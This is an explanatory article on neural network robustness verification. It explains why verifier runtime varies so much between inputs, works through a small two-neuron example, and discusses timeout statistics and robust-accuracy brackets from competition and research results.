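# Why some inputs to a neural network take far longer to verify than others

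## What a verifier is asked, and the stages in which it answers

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes a number, called a class score, for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Researchers have known for more than a decade that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can change this answer. Testing can find such changes, but it cannot show that none exist. A verifier is a program that tries either to find such a change or to prove that there is none.

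How long this takes varies greatly from input to input, even on a single network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test cases built from six image classifiers. To choose the cases, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on 10,000 images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For every classifier, the verifier settled some images within ten seconds and had not settled others when it reached the limit.

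### The question as a formula

A verification instance is a single problem given to a verifier, consisting of a network, an input x, the correct class k of x, and a region of allowed variations of x. A single number, the perturbation radius ε, usually defines the region, which then contains every input x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. This region is a ball in the ℓ∞ norm; other norms give regions of other shapes. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical ε is 2/255, or two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The network is locally robust at x if it assigns class k to every input in the region.

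Write fⱼ(x′) for the score of class j at the point x′. The margin at x′ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

M(x′) = fₖ(x′) − max { fⱼ(x′) : j ≠ k }

The classifier is right at x′ when M(x′) is positive. At the unperturbed input, M(x) is the clean margin, and a single run of the network gives it. What decides the instance is the worst-case margin, the smallest margin anywhere in the region:

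m = min { M(x′) : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

The verifier has to find out whether m > 0. If so, the input is robust. Otherwise, the region contains a counterexample, which is a point that the network classifies differently or where two classes tie.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, expressed verification problems in general this way, as questions about the sign of a global minimum. They also pointed out that a verifier does not need to find the minimum, m. Any lower bound on m that is above zero proves the input robust, and any single point with a negative margin proves that it is not robust. Verification is quick when the verifier finds such a bound or point early.

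The robustness radius is the distance from x to the nearest point where the classification changes. The input is robust at every ε below this radius and non-robust at every ε above it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) noted in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that repeated calls to a verifier can therefore estimate the radius by bisection.

Finding the sign of m is NP-complete for the networks discussed here, a result that Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, trace to the early verifier Reluplex. No known method is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem. But the result concerns the worst possible instances, and it doesn't show how many ordinary test images resemble them.

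### What the answers mean

A complete verifier always returns a correct yes or no if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", because it analyses a simplified description of the network that allows more behaviour than the network has. In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some inputs undecided, as Tjeng and colleagues observed, although a longer limit will resolve more of them.

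A run can end in four ways. The verifier may prove the input robust, or it may return a counterexample, which shows that the input is not robust. An incomplete method may finish without a conclusion, called "unknown", or the run may reach its time limit, called a "timeout". Published results often merge unknowns and timeouts. The competition gives no points for either, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which used α,β-CROWN to check parts of image networks, limited each query to 45 seconds of search and reported unfinished queries as unknown. These made up 1% to 5% of the queries in its main results, depending on the dataset.

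Verifiers report results as SAT or UNSAT, labels that come from logic solvers and often cause confusion. The query describes a counterexample, which is a point in the region where the margin is not positive. **UNSAT** ("unsatisfiable") means that no such point exists, so the result is **robust**. **SAT** means that the solver found one, so the result is **non-robust**.

When the margin is very close to zero, even the correct answer can depend on rounding. Computers evaluate networks with finite precision, so two programs can compute different signs for the same tiny margin. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition had to write a rule for such cases. A counterexample that holds only up to a tolerance of 0.0001 in the outputs still earns full points, but the organisers do not treat it as refuting another tool's proof.

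### Bounds on a neuron, and the triangle relaxation

Most verifiers focus on networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(z, 0), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose that z stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u as the input moves around the region. There are three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and its output is 0.
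- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and its output is z.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable: as far as the bounds can tell, it may be off at some points of the region and on at others.

In the first two cases the neuron acts as a linear function. If every neuron were stable, each score would be linear over the whole region and the verifier could compute the worst-case margin directly. All the difficulty of verifying a ReLU network comes from the unstable neurons.

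The cheapest way to get l and u is interval bound propagation, which works through the network one layer at a time. Let a layer compute Wx + b, and let l and u now hold the lower and upper bounds of all its inputs. Split the weight matrix W into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights and sets the rest to zero, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones. Then:

new lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

new upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

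To minimise a sum, the formula sets each input with a positive weight to its lowest value and each input with a negative weight to its highest. The ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses an equivalent form that tracks the centre and half-width of each interval. The centres go through the layer as an ordinary input would, and the half-widths are multiplied by |W|, the matrix of absolute weights. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

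Interval bounds are exact for the sums in the first layer, where the input coordinates can vary independently. They lose accuracy in later layers because the formula still treats neurons as independent when they are not. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and another x₁ − x₂, so both range from −2 to 2. Their sum is 2x₁, which also ranges from −2 to 2. Interval bounds put it between −4 and 4 because they allow both neurons to reach their extremes at once, which no input can cause. Errors of this kind build up with depth.

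A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. For that it needs linear expressions, and an unstable ReLU is not linear. The usual remedy is a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that contains everything the network can do. For an unstable neuron with output y, the triangle relaxation is

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last constraint keeps the output on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together the three constraints enclose a triangle, and the true ReLU runs along its two lower edges. The relaxation also allows every other point in the triangle, although the real neuron can't produce them. The gap is greatest at z = 0, where the upper line has height −lu/(u − l). *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) works through an example with l = −4 and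 u = 4, in which the relaxed neuron can output 2 at z = 0 while the real one outputs 0.

With such lines in place of the unstable neurons, a verifier can use a method called CROWN, which works backwards from the margin to the input and replaces each layer by its bounds in terms of the layer before. This produces a linear function a·x′ + c that lies below the margin everywhere in the region. A linear function is easy to minimize over a box. The verifier sets each coordinate to its lowest allowed value where its coefficient is positive and to its highest where the coefficient is negative. If the minimum is above zero, the input is robust.

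### The stages of a run

Current verifiers combine these tools in a fairly standard order. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) examined three verifiers. All three ran an attack and computed an incomplete bound before any branching, and two tightened that bound in a further step.

| Stage | Starts from | Ends the run if it finds | Rough cost |
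|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | The instance alone | A counterexample | One gradient pass per step and starting point |
| Cheap bounds | The instance alone | A lower bound on m above zero | From two runs of the network upwards |
| Optimised bounds | The cheap bounds | A lower bound on m above zero | Around a hundred bounding passes |
| Branch and bound, or mixed-integer programming | The bounds on every neuron so far | A counterexample, or a proof covering the whole region | Anything up to the time limit |

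**Adversarial attack.** The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from many points in the region, moves each one in the direction that lowers the margin, and brings it back whenever a step leaves the region. The effort is adjustable, and one competition benchmark used 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points to remove images with counterexamples. A failed attack still gives an upper limit on m, which is the lowest margin it reached.

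The attack often settles non-robust inputs without any need for the later stages. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) used α,β-CROWN on four sets of instances from large image networks, and the attack settled every SAT instance before branching began. This result is slightly less impressive than it looks, because a non-robust input times out if both the attack and the search miss its counterexample, and it then can't be counted as SAT. Such inputs can exist. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, contains deliberately planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding.

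If the attack fails, the verifier tries to prove the property, starting with bounds that are quick to compute. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, one backward bounding pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient pass. The complete calculation takes longer because relaxing each unstable neuron requires its bounds l and u, and the tightest way they describe to get these is to run a backward pass from each neuron in turn. Many verifiers save time by using interval bounds for some neurons instead.

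This stage can also narrow a question that it does not settle. For a ten-class network, the verifier has to rule out nine wrong classes. Often the bounds rule out most of them at once and leave the later stages only one or two, whose scores are close to the correct class's.

**Optimised bounds.** The backward pass bounds each unstable neuron from below with a line, y ≥ αz, whose slope α can be anything between 0 and 1. Any such slope gives a valid lower bound on m, but some give a much better one. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise this bound. The MATLAB documentation gives 100 steps as the default, so this stage takes very roughly a hundred times as much computation as a single pass.

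**Branch and bound** is a search that handles whatever the earlier stages leave unresolved. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z < 0. The neuron is linear in each case, so its triangle disappears and the bounds improve. The verifier then bounds both cases, drops any whose lower bound is above zero, and splits the rest again. Each subproblem is a node of a search tree, which can grow very quickly. When there are few input coordinates, it can be better to split the input region instead. Li, Zhong and colleagues describe graphics processors handling tens of thousands of subproblems at once, so the tree has to become large before the search is slow.

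The search ends with a proof when no open nodes are left, or with a counterexample as soon as the verifier finds one in any node. The number of unstable neurons limits the depth of the tree, because once the verifier has split them all, only linear problems remain. This limit makes the method complete, but for a network with hundreds of unstable neurons the tree can still be too large to search in practice.

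**Mixed-integer programming.** On smaller networks the verifier can instead hand the problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable neuron a variable a that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), with the constraints

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ ua,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 0 these constraints force y = 0, and when a = 1 they force y = z, so the description is exact. If a can be anything from 0 to 1, the two upper limits on y cross at a = (z − l)/(u − l), and the largest permitted y is u(z − l)/(u − l), which is again the upper line of the triangle. The optimiser also starts from much the same relaxation and searches by branching, in this case on the values of a.

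### When a robust input needs no search

An input's cost depends mainly on which of these stages settles it. For a robust input there is an exact condition for avoiding the search. Call the lower bound that a relaxation gives B, and define the relaxation gap as g = m − B, the amount by which the bound falls short of the true worst-case margin. A valid lower bound never exceeds m, so g is never negative. Rearranged, the bound is

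B = m − g

The verifier has its proof when B > 0, so it proves a robust input without search exactly when **m exceeds g**.

This follows from the definitions, and it separates two things that can each make an input slow to verify. The worst-case margin m is a property of the network and the input, so it is the same for every verifier. The gap g also depends on the relaxation, and it varies between inputs even when the method stays the same. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its profile of instance difficulty, which lists a small positive margin and a large gap in the interval bounds as separate components.

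Suppose that on some input the interval bounds have a gap of 3, CROWN a gap of 0.8 and α-CROWN a gap of 0.4. If the margin m is 1, CROWN gives a bound of 0.2 and the run ends almost at once. If m is 0.5, CROWN gives only −0.3, but α-CROWN, the next stage, gives 0.1 and completes the proof. If m is 0.3, the input is still robust, but the best bound is −0.1, so the verifier must search, splitting neurons to make up the missing 0.1. Reducing the margin from 0.5 to 0.3 therefore moves the input from a stage with a predictable running time to one that may use up the time limit.

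None of this can be determined before the verifier runs, because computing m would already settle whether the input is robust. The first stages give only the difference between m and g, which is B, and the lowest margin that the attack reached. The value of m lies between these two numbers. For a non-robust input the condition can never hold, because m is zero or negative and no valid lower bound can exceed it. The time such an input takes depends on how soon the attack or the search finds a counterexample.

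The 2026 competition gives some idea of how much the early stages can do alone. One entrant, SuperSimple, was a deliberately minimal tool that ran only PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN. By the count of Ladner and colleagues, it returned 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% as many as the 1,182 from the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, about 27% of the winner's 1,982. The proof count probably understates what fast bounds achieve on ordinary inputs, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks, and because the designers of several image benchmarks had already removed the images that plain CROWN could prove.

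When a network has been trained to be easy to verify, the early stages can leave almost no search to do. Tjeng and colleagues checked a handwritten-digit classifier that had been trained to keep the relaxation tight, using ε = 0.1. Computing the bounds took 3.44 seconds per image on average, while solving the remaining mixed-integer problem took 0.08 seconds, with a median of zero search nodes.

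## Five inputs to one small network, worked through

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is small enough to verify by hand, and it already produces most of the different kinds of run. Take a two-class network in which the correct class always scores 2.5 and the other class scores ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The margin is then

M(x₁, x₂) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The five inputs are the points (a, 0) with a = −2.5, −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Each coordinate may change by up to ε = 1, and only a differs between instances.

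### The bounds for any a

The two neurons compute the sums z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and their outputs are y₁ and y₂. In the region around (a, 0), x₁ runs from a − 1 to a + 1 and x₂ from −1 to 1, so both sums run from l = a − 2 to u = a + 2. Both neurons are unstable when −2 < a < 2, and the formulas below apply to that case.

Interval bounds let each output reach its own maximum, a + 2, at the same time as the other:

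interval bound = 2.5 − 2(a + 2)

As in the earlier example with these two sums, no input makes both peak together, and the triangle relaxation captures part of this. Since u − l = 4, its upper line for each neuron is y ≤ (a + 2)(z − a + 2)/4. Adding the two lines cancels x₂, because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, and the total is largest at x₁ = a + 1, where it equals 1.5(a + 2). So

triangle bound = 2.5 − 1.5(a + 2)

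Optimising the slopes, as α-CROWN does, changes nothing here. The slopes belong to the lower lines, and both outputs enter the margin with a minus sign, so only the upper lines matter.

The true worst case is also easy to find. This margin is a constant minus a sum of ReLUs, which makes it a concave function, and a concave function on a box takes its minimum at a corner. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* uses the same fact to build test cases with known answers. Here the worst corners are (a + 1, 1) and (a + 1, −1), and

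m = 2.5 − ReLU(a + 2) − ReLU(a)

An ordinary verifier does not look for this shortcut, so it has to work with the bounds.

### Three inputs that need no search

For **a = −2.5**, both sums stay between −4.5 and −0.5, so both neurons are off everywhere in the region. The margin is 2.5 at every point, and interval bounds prove the input robust immediately.

For **a = −1**, both sums run from −3 to 1, so both neurons are unstable. Each can output at most 1, which gives an interval bound of 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. This is well below the true worst case of 1.5, but it is above zero, so the verifier can complete the proof without determining when either neuron is on.

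At **a = −0.5**, the sums run from −2.5 to 1.5. The interval bound is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, which is negative and so fails to verify the input. The triangle bound is 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25, which is enough to verify it, although it is 0.75 below the true worst case of 1.

### The input that needs a search

At a = 0 both sums run from −2 to 2. The interval bound is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 and the triangle bound is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) begin the worked example in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* with the same two neurons over the same region. They get the same limits on the sum of the outputs, 4 from intervals and 3 from linear relaxation.

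An attack is also inconclusive, because the lowest margin it can reach is 0.5, which occurs all along the edge x₁ = 1. The early stages therefore establish only that m lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The input is robust, but the verifier has to branch to prove it.

Suppose that it splits neuron 1 first.

- With neuron 1 off, y₁ = 0. The other output is at most 2, so the bound is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and this half is finished.
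- With neuron 1 on, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. Neuron 2 still has its triangle, whose upper line is y₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. The total is at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). The bound is −0.5, the same as before the split.

The second half, where z₁ ≥ 0, showed no improvement because the relaxation's error moved to neuron 2. At (1, 1), the real neuron 2 receives a sum of 0 and outputs 0, while the relaxed one can output 1. Recomputing the range of z₂ for this half does not help, since z₂ can still be anything from −2 to 2.

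So the verifier splits neuron 2 as well. With neuron 2 off, the total is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2. With it on, the total is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, again at most 2. Both bounds are 0.5, and the search is over:

```
whole region              bound −0.5    split neuron 1
├─ neuron 1 off           bound  0.5    proved
└─ neuron 1 on            bound −0.5    split neuron 2
   ├─ neuron 2 off        bound  0.5    proved
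   └─ neuron 2 on         bound  0.5    proved
```

The tree has five nodes, three of which are proved leaves. Splitting both neurons in every branch would have taken seven nodes, so the early proof on the "off" side avoided two. Counting nodes is a reasonable way to measure the work of verification, because *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that the number of subproblems often approximates the total bounding time well.

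The verifier could split the input region instead of the neurons, and the number of nodes then depends on which coordinate it cuts. Cutting x₁ at 0 gives a left half with a triangle bound of about 1.17 and a right half with about −0.17. Cutting the right half again at x₁ = 0.5 gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, so this search also takes five nodes. If the first cut is across x₂, both halves have a bound of about −0.17, and the whole proof takes eleven nodes when the remaining cuts are midpoint cuts across x₁. Bunel and colleagues tested a simple rule of cutting the longest side, but here both sides have length 2, so the rule gives a tie. Their more careful rule, which compares coordinates by the bound on the worse half, also gives a tie.

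### The input with a counterexample

At a = 0.5 the clean margin is 1.5, so the network classifies the input correctly. Near this point both neurons are on and the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁. Its gradient lies along the x₁ axis, so one attack step of length 1 reaches (1.5, 0), where the margin is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. This point is a counterexample, so the run ends before the verifier computes any bounds.

The set of counterexamples is also large. Every point in the region with x₁ ≥ 1.25 is one, and these points fill one eighth of the region, so twenty random guesses would hit at least one of them about 93% of the time.

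The bounds for this input are the worst of the five, −2.5 from intervals and −1.25 from the triangle relaxation, but they don't affect the result. Even a verifier without an attack could finish quickly. The relaxation is lowest on the edge x₁ = 1.5, and the real network outputs −0.5 everywhere on that edge. A verifier that never tested such points would still get the answer after splitting both neurons. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) notes that a subproblem yields a counterexample if its bound is still negative once every unstable neuron is split.

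### The five runs compared

| Input | Unstable neurons | Clean margin | Interval bound | Triangle bound | Worst-case margin | Robustness radius | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.5, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Interval bounds |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Interval bounds |
| (−0.5, 0) | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | Triangle bound |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Search with five nodes |
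| (0.5, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Attack |

The first four inputs have the same clean margin, 2.5, although one needs a search and another has no unstable neurons. The clean margin doesn't measure how fast the other class's score rises nearby, and for these four inputs that score is zero at the centre of the region.

The number of unstable neurons doesn't predict how long verification takes either. Each of the last four inputs has two, yet three of those runs end at different stages and the fourth ends in a search. The inputs differ in how far each neuron can go above zero. At a = −1, a neuron can output at most 1, so approximating it loosely adds little error. At a = 0, it can output up to 2, and the triangle's gap has grown from 0.5 to 1 while the worst-case margin has shrunk from 1.5 to 0.5.

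The triangle bound can be exact even with two unstable neurons. Bunel and colleagues use a toy network with output −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), where both inputs range from −2 to 2, and ask whether the output always stays above −5. Interval bounds give −8, which is too low to prove this. The upper lines of the two triangles have opposite slopes and sum to a constant 4, so the triangle bound is −4, which is the exact minimum and proves the property without any search. (The paper prints this bound as −3, but the output at (2, 2) is −4.)

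The robustness radius tracks the work needed for verification more closely. For a ≤ 0, the nearest point on the decision boundary lies diagonally from the input, because raising x₁ and x₂ together by r raises their sum by 2r. The boundary is at a + 2r = 2.5, so r = (2.5 − a)/2. For a = 0.5, both neurons are already on, and the shortest way to the boundary is straight to x₁ = 1.25, a distance of 0.75. Of the four robust inputs, only the one with radius 1.25, the closest to the allowed change of 1, needs a search.

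Verification time depends on which side of the limit the input is on, as well as its distance from the limit. The radii at a = 0 and a = 0.5 both differ from 1 by 0.25, but a = 0 needs a search, while a single attack step settles a = 0.5.

Moving a continuously shows where the stages change over:

- Below a = −0.75, where the radius is above 1.625, interval bounds are enough.
- From there up to a = −1/3, where the radius is about 1.42, the triangle bound completes the proof.
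- From a = −1/3 up to a = 0.25, where the radius falls to 1, the input is robust but the verifier must search.
- From a = 0.25 onwards the input is not robust.

A tighter relaxation would move the first two of these thresholds to the right, but not the third. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, relax several neurons together instead of one at a time. For these two neurons at a = 0, their method adds the constraint 2y₁ + 2y₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, this means y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + x₁, which is at most 2. The bound rises from −0.5 to the exact answer, 0.5, so no search is needed.

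Checking the four corners, where the margins are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5, would also have settled a = 0. But the number of corners doubles with every input coordinate, so a 784-pixel digit image has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, and most networks do not have a concave margin. The corner-based instances in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* are larger versions of the a = 0 case. They subtract many ReLUs from a constant, and each ReLU can be set to switch exactly at the unperturbed input, as both neurons do here. α,β-CROWN proved 19 of the 22 instances within a limit of 600 seconds each, averaging about 170 seconds with timeouts included.

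## How cost is spread over the inputs of one network

Practical image classifiers have thousands of neurons instead of two, but a verifier still settles most of their inputs with little or no search, and a small share of the inputs takes most of the time. Tjeng and colleagues measured this in the late 2010s on two standard image sets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They recorded how many search nodes their mixed-integer verifier explored for each test image, with a limit of 1,200 seconds on the search. In nine of their eleven combinations of network and ε, the median image needed no nodes. The image that needed the most search took 185,500 nodes.

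The table gives the node counts for four of their MNIST networks. Adversarial training means training on images that an attack has altered, and certified training means training against a computed bound on the worst case.

| Network | ε | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, adversarial training | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 2,129 | 11,625 | 103,481 |
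| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 0 | 3,529 | 20,195 | 31,559 | 50,360 |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 0 | 1,557 | 4,319 | 28,064 | 185,500 |
| One hidden layer, certified training | 0.1 | 39 | 21,689 | 27,120 | 29,770 | 29,887 |

The solver finished every image on the first network, so its row shows the whole distribution. At least 95% of the images needed three nodes or fewer, while a single image accounted for about 12% of all the nodes explored. The mean was 87 nodes, far more than most images needed and far fewer than the hard ones did.

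The last row looks less extreme only because of the time limit. The solver ran out of time on 16.45% of that network's images, so most of the counts at the top of the distribution show how far the search got in 1,200 seconds, which is why they bunch just below 30,000. The number of nodes these images need is unknown and could be much larger.

Node counts somewhat exaggerate the spread in running time, because the verifier also has to compute bounds for the images that need no search.

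### Solved quickly or not at all

Newer verifiers that run on graphics processors show a similar imbalance. Kaulen and colleagues gave three of them 600 seconds per instance. One of their test sets, the Marabou benchmark, has 500 instances on a single CIFAR-10 network, and each tests whether one wrong class can score higher than the correct one. Each verifier solved between 176 and 193 instances, but only 11 to 15 of those took longer than ten seconds. Less than 5% of the runs still going after ten seconds finished within the time limit.

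Almost all the computing time went into runs that produced no answer. α,β-CROWN solved 193 instances and left 307 unsolved. At 600 seconds each, the unsolved ones took about 51.2 hours, or 99% of the 51.73 GPU hours that it used in total. The 193 answers together cost little more than half an hour. (The purpose of the study was to recognise hopeless runs and stop them early.)

The researchers chose this network because it had the most timeouts in an earlier competition. But the pattern also appears on ordinary test images. A CIFAR-10 network called ResNet 2B correctly classified 703 of the first 1,000 test images, and the researchers ran α,β-CROWN on those 703. It failed to finish 84 of them (12%), which took about 92% of the time.

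A fully connected MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons was an exception. Unfinished runs took just under half of α,β-CROWN's time, and solved runs averaged 67 seconds. α,β-CROWN spent up to 240 seconds tightening its bounds with mixed-integer programming on this network, which probably explains why so many runs had middling running times. The other two verifiers spent at least 95% of their time on unfinished runs, so the gap between quick and unfinished runs depends partly on the verification method.

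### What a longer limit buys

If most unfinished runs were close to an answer, a longer time limit would settle them. Liao, Genest and colleagues tested this in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) by running α,β-CROWN on seven networks with limits of 10, 30 and 2,000 seconds. The table shows four of the networks. The last column gives the number of images for which the verifier found no proof and the attack found no counterexample.

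| Network | ε | Proved in 10 s | Proved in 30 s | Proved in 2,000 s | Undecided at 2,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 33% | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 23% | 28% | 28% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2/255 | 34% | 40% | 42% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 8/255 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

The ResNet was trained to be easy to verify, and the verifier settled each of its images in two seconds on average. On the other six networks, raising the limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds added zero to five percentage points and multiplied the mean time per image by 43 to 61. Liao and colleagues explain that the number of branches a verifier can process grows only in proportion to the time allowed, while the number required can grow exponentially.

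A better method can decide many more images than a longer time limit can. Half of the images on the 5-layer network were still undecided after 2,000 seconds. On a network of the same shape, at the same ε, the version of α,β-CROWN with mixed-integer tightening left only about 10% undecided after 600 seconds.

Another example from the 2026 competition is a set of 186 instances on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Ladner and colleagues report that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each.

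Many verification runs on large image networks still don't finish. In Kaulen's runs of α,β-CROWN on six classifiers, 2,994 of the 60,000 reached the 1,000-second limit. The share ranged from 1.32% to 14.33% across the networks. These unfinished runs alone took about 830 hours.

### Why the average depends on the limit

A run that reaches the limit enters the average as if it had taken exactly that long, so a mean running time depends heavily on the limit. Let S(t) be the fraction of runs still going after t seconds. The mean recorded time under a limit of L seconds is then

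mean(L) = ∫₀ᴸ S(t) dt

Raising the limit by one second adds S(L) seconds to the mean, because every run that is still going uses the extra second.

The results for the 5-layer MNIST network fit this formula well. About 55% of the images were undecided after 30 seconds and 50% after 2,000. Raising the limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds should therefore add between 985 and 1,084 seconds to the mean, and it rose by 1,007, from 18.9 to 1,026. If half of the runs never finish, the mean keeps growing by half a second for every second added to the limit.

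Even with a fixed time limit, the mean may be far from almost all the running times. On the Marabou benchmark, α,β-CROWN averaged about 372 seconds per instance, but nearly every run took either less than ten seconds or the full 600.

The median does not change when the time limit rises, provided more than half of the runs have already finished. For ResNet 2B, the mean was 78 seconds, but the published totals imply that the median was below 16 seconds. The median describes the typical input well but not the total time, which comes mostly from the slow inputs. It is also uninformative on the Marabou benchmark, where more than half of the runs were unfinished, so the median was the time limit.

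**Penalised averages**, which are common in comparisons of logic solvers, count each unfinished run as a multiple of the time limit: twice the limit for PAR2 and ten times for PAR10. For ResNet 2B this would give about 149 seconds under PAR2 and 723 under PAR10. The 84 unfinished runs account for 99% of the PAR10 total, so it is nearly a count of timeouts. That is useful for ranking verifiers, because it rewards solving more instances, but it does not estimate how long anyone would have to wait.

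Solved-versus-time curves, also called cactus plots, show how many instances a verifier has solved within any given time. Ladner and colleagues plot one for each benchmark. A longer time limit extends the curve without changing the earlier part, so readers can see how many instances would have been solved under a shorter limit. When nearly all the answers come early, the curve rises steeply and then levels off. The curve does not show which instances were solved, so two verifiers with identical curves may have solved different ones. The competition's scores use only the end of the curve, since a correct answer earns the same points whenever it arrives within the time limit.

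### What unfinished inputs do to robustness figures

People usually verify many inputs to estimate how robust a network is overall. One common measure is adversarial error, the percentage of test images that the network either misclassifies or can be made to misclassify by an allowed change. If every verification run finishes, the results give the exact adversarial error. Otherwise they give a range, where the lower end counts only the images known to fail and the upper end also counts the unfinished ones.

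Tjeng and colleagues found that adversarial error was between 4.21% and 7.21% for the small convolutional network with adversarial training, and between 14.36% and 30.81% for the network with one hidden layer. The width of the second range, 16.45 percentage points, equals the share of images on which the solver ran out of time.

A bracket on adversarial error can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. The solver finished every image for a second network, which had the same architecture as the small convolutional one but used certified training, so its adversarial error is known to be exactly 4.38%. The first network's error could be slightly lower than this or much higher. If just 18 of its 300 unfinished images had counterexamples, it would be less robust than the second.

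The same problem affects the six classifiers in the 2026 competition report. The measure here is robust accuracy, the percentage of images that the network classifies correctly and robustly. The percentage proved is the lower limit, and adding the percentage left unfinished gives the upper limit. TinyImageNet is a collection of photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and ε | Network | Proved robust | Unfinished | Robust accuracy |
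|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At ε = 2/255, the standard network's proved percentage is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but the wide network may still be more robust because their brackets overlap. The brackets also overlap in the other two pairs. Published comparisons usually give only the proved percentage, which depends on how easy a network is to verify as well as how robust it is.

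In the network with one hidden layer, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero. Ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the share of images whose verification did not finish fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. The upper bound on adversarial error dropped from 30.81% to 18.26%, while the lower bound rose slightly, to 15.03%. The change made the network easier to verify, but these figures do not show that it became more robust.

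A second verifier can narrow the gap between the lower and upper limits without any change to the network. For the original network, another method had already proved 372 of the 1,645 unfinished images robust. Combining the two methods' proofs would lower the upper limit from 30.81% to 27.09%.

### Why unfinished inputs are not a random sample

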